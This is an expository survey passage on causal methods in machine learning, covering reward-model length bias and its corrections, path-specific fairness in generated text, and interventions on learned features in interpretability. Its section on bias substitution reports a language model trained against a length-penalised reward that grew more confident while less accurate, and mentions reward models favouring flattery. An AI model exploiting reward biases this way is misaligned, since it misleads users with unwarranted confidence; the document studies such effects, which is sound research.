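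The assumptions are easier to accept for typos than for length. A model asked to change an answer's length will often add or remove explanations too. RATE counts these changes as part of the effect of length, so its estimate still mixes the effect of padding with that of information. A reward model with a small length effect can also still have other biases. The accuracy of FsfairX, one of the models tested, fell from 88% to 50% on RM-Bench when the correct answer was the plainer one.

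### Training on rewritten answers

Rewriting can also supply training data. In Crome, the method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. Nobody has to list the spurious ones. The reward model then trains on the original data and two kinds of new pairs:

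- One answer is a rewrite of the other that is better or worse in a single relevant attribute. The better answer should win.
- Two answers appear under an unrelated question, so that neither is useful. They should tie.

Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%, using Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a design that compares two answers directly. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 82.5%. With Bradley–Terry scoring, accuracy was 79.1% for ordinary training, 83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome, although RRM did better than Crome on the hardest chat questions. Crome also did better than both on reWordBench, which changes the wording or formatting of the test examples without changing their meaning. When a smaller open model wrote the training examples, Crome's accuracy on reWordBench was 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training.

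Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that the relevant attributes don't affect the spurious ones. Length breaks this assumption whenever a fuller explanation takes more words. The tied pairs are meant to handle such cases, but a model can satisfy them and still reward length when an answer is relevant. For example, a score of relevance × (quality + length) would produce ties under unrelated questions but still favour longer answers under related ones. The results on reWordBench suggest that in practice the training does more than teach the model to score irrelevant answers equally.

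*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts. It reports that the model's scores are much less sensitive to response length and to flattery of the user.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward with a length penalty. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which consists of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither TriviaQA accuracy nor stated confidence, so the penalty was responsible.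 This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss a failed correction because the language model writes new answers as it trains. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes the answers worse, even if we know the true quality of every test answer. In their construction, the same corrected reward model leads to each of these outcomes, depending on which language model developers train with it.

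They also re-examined the length regression from the RM-Bench table and found that, across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. After this correction, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers among those to the same question. For one reward model, using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 3.6 points.

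They propose measuring other attributes, including confidence and flattery, in the answers that the language model writes after training. None of the 30 published works they surveyed had reported enough to show that a correction removed a bias rather than moving it to another attribute. The CIRM researchers did measure all five of their attributes after training. In one comparison, the length penalty raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, while CIRM left it at 0.49. A test of length alone would miss this small increase.

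### Fair and unfair paths

Deciding which influences to block becomes a moral and legal question when the treatment is sex or race. In a dataset on graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. In a causal graph, sex could affect admission directly or through the choice of department. Some people would consider the second path fair, while others would ask why women and men chose different departments.

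*Path-specific fairness* removes the effects along paths judged unfair and keeps the others. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) defined discrimination as an effect along an unfair path and proposed making predictions as if that effect were absent or small. In the same year, Zhang and Bareinboim divided the observed gap between two groups, x₀ and x₁, into three parts. With W for the mediators, these are

direct = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) − Y(x₀, W(x₀)) | x₀]

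indirect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) − Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀]

spurious = E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₁] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₀]

The observed gap is the sum of three parts. The first two are the NDE and the TIE among people in group x₀. The third arises when the groups differ in ways that sex or race did not cause, such as a difference in age between the men and women in a survey.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, apply this to generated text. In their example, an analyst asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary, but to keep differences that arise through education. (US law has a related idea, *business necessity*, for factors that an employer may justifiably use even if they produce a gap.)

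Their method, CFG, has five steps:

1. Identify which attributes the request supplies and which the story must add.
2. Estimate how these attributes are related in survey data.
3. Draw a causal graph, or have a language model propose one.
4. Change the data so that the unwanted effects disappear. Each person keeps their rank, so a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women would receive the salary that 70% of comparable men earn less than.
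5. Draw a person's attributes from the changed data, and tell the language model to write a story that contains them.

The graph describes people in the world, whereas the mediators in Vig and colleagues' work were parts of the network. CFG therefore needs the same assumptions as a study of people. The graph must be correct, the survey must represent the relevant population, and there must be no unmeasured confounding between the attributes that the story adds.

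Some choices of permitted path also require stronger assumptions. If the analyst permits every path through employment but no other path through education, education would have to respond to sex when it affects employment but not when it affects salary directly. This makes education a recanting witness, like confidence in the training programme. Permitting every path through education avoids the problem. Otherwise, CFG relies on the cross-world assumption that people keep the same rank in both hypothetical worlds.

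Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with four language models on three US surveys and one synthetic population. The table shows the average size, in percentage points, of each effect on the final attribute in the story, such as salary or diabetes.

| Effect the analyst removes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Indirect | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Spurious | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| All three (total gap) | 6.6 | 0.5 |

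In the synthetic population, where the true graph is known, the gap between women and men in the chance of earning less than $50,000 was 9.3 points. The gap fell to 4.2 points when CFG removed everything except the paths through education.

These results provide little evidence about bias in the language models themselves, because CFG chooses the education, job and salary before the model starts writing. The model only has to include them in the story, and a separate model that read the stories recovered at least 98.7% of the chosen values. CFG needs no access to the model's weights, which makes it practical for closed models. But a story with a fair salary can still describe a woman in stereotyped terms, and Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule this out. For the three surveys, they measured the remaining effects with the same graph that CFG relied on to remove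 unwanted effects, so those results would not expose a mistake in the graph.

### Can we vary sex or race and hold everything else fixed?

To compute a direct effect of sex, we have to be able to change sex without changing the other mechanisms in the graph. This property is called *modularity*. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that it does not hold for social categories. A causal graph treats sex as a trait that comes first and then affects what a person studies, what job they have and how others treat them. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

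Moving diagonally is part of what makes a chess piece a bishop, not an effect of being one, so we can't ask how a bishop would fare if it moved like a rook but remained a bishop. Similarly, if expectations about what women study help to make up the category "woman", we can't cut the arrow from sex to department and assume that "woman" still means the same thing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that these social meanings make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, rather than mere irrationality about a physical feature. They propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of what constitutes a category. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers must say what a social category is before they discuss its causal effects.

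A common reply is that experiments manipulate a signal of sex or race, not the category itself. In the hiring experiment with invented CVs, for example, the researchers assigned names at random without changing anyone's race. The reply suits language models well, because a model receives only text, and changing a name or pronoun in a prompt is a well-defined intervention. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves illustrate a direct effect by imagining that every applicant to Berkeley had to report the same sex on the form.

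The reply answers only part of the objection. A name may also suggest a person's class, age or religion, so its effect is not necessarily the effect of race alone. And to explain why treating two names differently is racial discrimination, we have to say what the names mean to readers, which brings back the question of what the category of race consists of.

The reply also does not help with effects that occur before anyone reads the signal. CFG's graph includes an arrow from sex to education, but changing a pronoun in a prompt does not change anyone's schooling. The method can still be used as a rule for altering data, such as giving women the salaries of men with the same education and rank. However, if we doubt that sex is a cause in the required sense, we have to defend that rule on moral grounds, because we can't claim that its output is what these women would have earned as men.

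## Can a learned feature be a treatment or a mediator?

Statisticians developed causal inference for variables such as enrolment and education, which exist before the analysis, are distinct, and can change separately, at least in principle. Learned features often lack all three properties. An analyst chooses them, sometimes by searching for those with the largest effect. They share neurons, so changing one can change others. People may also disagree about what a feature stands for, much as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann questioned what it means to vary sex or race. If so, "the effect of the gender feature" may not be a single quantity, however precisely we measure it.

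### One feature with two effects

Suppose that two numbers inside a network, a₁ and a₂, determine its output:

y = a₁ + a₂

If we raise a₁ by 1 and hold a₂ fixed, y rises by 1. Now describe the same state with two other numbers:

b₁ = a₁

b₂ = a₁ + a₂

The network is the same, and b₁ equals a₁. But y equals b₂, so raising b₁ by 1 with b₂ fixed doesn't change y, because a₂ must fall by 1 to keep b₂ fixed.

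Both answers are correct, because "the effect of a₁" is not fully defined until we say what else is held fixed. A causal graph of the job-training programme lists the other variables, but when a₁ is a direction in a representation, we can choose the remaining coordinates in infinitely many ways.

When researchers change a feature, they usually hold fixed everything at right angles to it, but the effect they measure then depends on the units. Suppose the output is a₁ and the feature is the sum a₁ + a₂. Raising the sum by 1 raises a₁ and a₂ by 0.5 each, so the output rises by 0.5. Doubling the scale of a₂ and halving every weight applied to it would leave the network's answers unchanged. But raising the same sum by 1 would then raise a₁, and therefore the output, by 0.8, and would raise a₂ by 0.2 in its old units.

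Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that features spread over overlapping neurons can count as variables if interventions on them behave like interventions on ordinary variables. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting one feature twice must leave only the second value. We can then translate the network into coordinates in which each feature is a separate variable.

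The a's pass this test, and so do the b's, but a mixture of the two fails. If we start with a₁ = a₂ = 1, set a₁ to 3 with a₂ fixed, and then set b₂ to 4 with b₁ fixed, y is 4. If we make the same two changes in the opposite order, y is 6. A learned feature can therefore be a treatment or a mediator once we have chosen a complete set of coordinates, but we can't use this condition to choose the set.

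### When is an intervention well defined?

Philosophers discussed this problem before it arose for neural networks. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many methods of causal inference give different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables, and argues that some choices of variables are better than others. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that badly defined variables can also make the standard algorithms that search data for causal relationships give wrong results.

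Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives a medical example with the same structure as b₂. Total cholesterol is mainly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two patients with the same total but different proportions of each can have very different risks. A trial that assigns people to a "medium" total therefore doesn't specify a single treatment, and randomising more patients won't fix that. A "length" direction in a reward model would be similarly ambiguous if it combined facts with padding.

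Epidemiologists such as Hernán and Taubman accept a variable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. The statistician Paul Holland went further and accepted only things that could be treatments in an experiment, while Pearl and others are more permissive. Dong proposes that the effect must be determinate and that the intervention must be a suitable way to find it. Whether a variable meets these requirements depends on the outcome and the purpose of the study. For example, total cholesterol may be a poor variable for studying heart disease but acceptable for studying something else.

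By this standard, overwriting a direction with a specified value while holding specified coordinates fixed is a well-defined intervention on the network's output. "Changing the model's concept of gender" is not well defined, because many different overwrites fit that description. Overwrites are operations on the computation graph, but "gender" is the name of a variable in the world graph.

A feature's prominence in a network's representations is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly, but the easy property explained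 far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Along that layer's two main directions of variation, the inputs formed clusters that differed only in the easy property. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A debiasing method that clusters representations could therefore miss a bias that is hard to compute, even if the network relies on it just as much.

### Patches that open a dormant path

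A patch can change the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is zero for every input, so the output depends on the input only through h₃. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the state from x = 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect, to make h₂ nonzero. The direction therefore seems to carry the input, but only because the patch created a state that no input produces.

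Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They gave the model an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to somebody, which the model should complete with "Mary". They trained two directions to change the model's record of which name came first, one in a feed-forward layer and one in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction removes the preference on average, and a larger reduction reverses it.

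| What they patched | Feed-forward layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The part of that direction that later weights can read | 13.5 | 127.5 |

In the feed-forward layer, patching the whole state slightly helped the model give the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of later weights eliminated most of this effect. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same removal, and other tests also supported the idea that the model uses the direction patched there.

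Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about the geometry of representations, and they object that even h₃ in the copying network would fail the test in the table's last row. When they patched only the part of the h₃ direction that affects y through the output weights, y rose to 1.8 instead of 5.

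That calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length. It gives 2.6 for the combined h₁ and h₂ direction, so h₃ looks worse than the direction it is supposed to beat. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling the readable part to length 1 would strengthen their point, but both directions then give the full 5. Neither version of the test singles out h₃ in this network.

Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer gives the "illusory" direction the role of h₃, but argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. That makes the distinction less arbitrary, though it still assumes that the components are the natural units. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure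 to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components may each contribute part of the effect.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Comparing a direction with the whole state avoids some of this argument. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if we divide a state into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can then have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

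The copying network is linear, so the effects of patching its components sum exactly to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the combined h₁ and h₂ direction raises y by 4. Patching along the direction h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4, for a total of 4. The first two effects always cancel in normal use, but patching only one of those directions prevents the cancellation.

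Training a direction makes such results common. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used, learns a direction that produces a desired answer when patched. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested directions in the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. For film reviews in the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the DAS direction moved the output three times as far as patching the whole state.

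Standard DAS trains a direction to have as large an effect as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect dropped close to that value across 14 models. The excess effect under standard DAS therefore came largely from its training objective. Standard DAS also found effects at places inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

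A researcher who searches for the direction with the strongest influence on a bias should therefore also report the effect of changing the whole state. This comparison can also mislead, because later layers may compensate for a change and make an important state look unimportant.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

An analyst who looks only for features that are straight directions can miss others, and allowing more flexible features removes that limit. Researchers in *causal abstraction* test whether a network implements a simple algorithm by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's state. They swap those parts between inputs and check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that this measure assumes that different variables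 occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the matching can use any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Each layer's state differs for every input.
- Each layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
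- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition explains much of the result. If every input produces a distinct hidden state, a complicated enough function can work like a lookup table. It identifies the original inputs from their hidden states, then substitutes a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100% accuracy on new examples with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, a flexible matching exceeded 80% before the network had learned anything. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

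The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the matching function from limited data. For one algorithm, which copies its first input, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with the flexible functions, probably because those functions were still too small. With linear functions, accuracy on the Mary and John task approached 100% only once the model was fully trained. Restricting the search to linear features therefore makes success more informative, but it relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions.

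Suppose someone finds a "gender variable" in a classifier and can change the classifier's decisions by swapping that variable's values. As a control, they should repeat the search in an untrained copy of the network. If the search works equally well there, it probably constructed the variable.

### When can data settle the choice of variables?

*Causal representation learning* studies when we can recover hidden variables from what they produce. The usual model is

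X = f(V)

where V is a set of causally related variables, X is what we observe, such as an image, and f is an unknown function that loses no information. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, explain why a single dataset of independent examples cannot reveal V without further assumptions.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are independent. An analyst who takes the a coordinates as the hidden variables draws no arrow between them, while one who takes the b coordinates draws an arrow from b₁ to b₂, because b₂ = b₁ + a₂. Both models can reproduce the observations exactly, since the unknown function f can absorb the change of coordinates.

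Suppose someone sets b₂ at random, regardless of b₁. In the second analyst's description, this changes one mechanism and removes the arrow from b₁ to b₂. In the first analyst's description, it makes a₂ = b₂ − a₁ depend on a₁. If we know that each new dataset comes from cutting one variable off from its causes, the first description no longer fits.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for two hidden variables, ordinary data plus one intervention of this kind on each variable are enough, unless the mechanisms happen to be finely tuned to one another. For any number of variables, two different interventions on each are enough. We don't need to know in advance which variable an intervention changed, but we must know how many variables there are, and f must be the same throughout. Each intervention must also remove all influence of its target's causes, since only weakening that influence is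 generally not enough.

Even then, we recover the variables only up to relabelling and rescaling, so we may not know which variable is which, and each may be on an arbitrary, possibly nonlinear scale. Raising a feature by one unit therefore has no fixed meaning. Patching avoids this problem because copying a feature's value from another input produces the same state on any scale. Setting a feature to its median does too, because rescaling can only preserve or reverse the order of the values. Setting it to zero can produce different states on different scales, which adds to the earlier difficulties with reference values.

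These theorems concern variables that generate data. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to apply such results to language models and describes *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. With enough variety among the pairs, the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Ordinary sparse autoencoders, like those used to remove gender features from the classifier of professors and nurses, have no such guarantee, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same states about equally well. Even a uniquely recovered feature may play no part in the model's computation, so researchers still have to intervene on it to find out.

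### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the estimand, the *intervention class* (the changes the experimenter can make) and the *equivalence class* (the explanations that fit the evidence equally well). They also sort evidence by the three levels, or rungs, of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
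|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Whether this layer causes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the change works on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would a different activation have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

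For the question in the last row, we can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed and any random choices kept the same. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for this question. It is much harder to show that an activation is the only mechanism, or that it represents "honesty" rather than something correlated with honesty, and rerunning one prompt is not enough to show either.

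In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) used language that could imply a higher rung than the method reached. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. In a typical two-rung gap, researchers trained a classifier on a model's activations and then wrote that the model "encodes" a concept. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap.

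Joshi and colleagues stress that these figures measure wording, not the truth of the findings. They counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a concept can be read from the activations. When they stopped counting 12 claims whose gap rested on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47.0%. Language models did the scoring, and the scores from seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The papers were not a formal random or stratified sample.

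### Does a successful edit need a unique feature?

Someone who wants a less biased model may not care whether a feature is unique. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge their understanding of models by results on well-chosen practical tasks. SHIFT greatly improved the worst-group accuracy of the classifier of professors and nurses, and that improvement doesn't depend on whether another set of features would have worked equally well.

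Joshi and colleagues accept part of this reply. A classifier needs only a representation that keeps the classes separable, and steering a model may require only the right group of dimensions, but editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual features. They also argue that success on a practical task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that hold for that task but fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt and classifiers of activations that fail on new kinds of data.

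Such a failure can happen in the copying network. Suppose x codes a person's gender as 1 or −1 and should not affect the output. One edit sets the combined h₁ and h₂ direction to zero, and another sets h₃ to zero. Then the network moves to a setting where h₁ is −x instead of x.

| Edit | Output when h₁ = x | Output when h₁ = −x |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | x |
| Combined h₁ and h₂ direction set to zero | 0 | 2x |
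| h₃ set to zero | 0 | 0 |

Both edits work perfectly in the original setting. The first changes the hidden state to (x/2, −x/2, x), which leaves gender in h₃ and uses h₁ to cancel it. In the new setting, h₁ reinforces gender instead of cancelling it, which doubles the bias. Monitoring the original model would give no warning, because that model ignores h₁ and behaves the same in both settings.

Finding a unique feature would not rule out every failure of this kind, since the later layers or the inputs could change in other ways. Testing the edit in varied settings is a more direct check, and the pragmatic reply holds for the settings tested. It does not show that the model has stopped using gender. After the first edit, the output no longer varies with gender in the original setting, but only because the network now uses gender twice, with opposite signs, and the two effects cancel.
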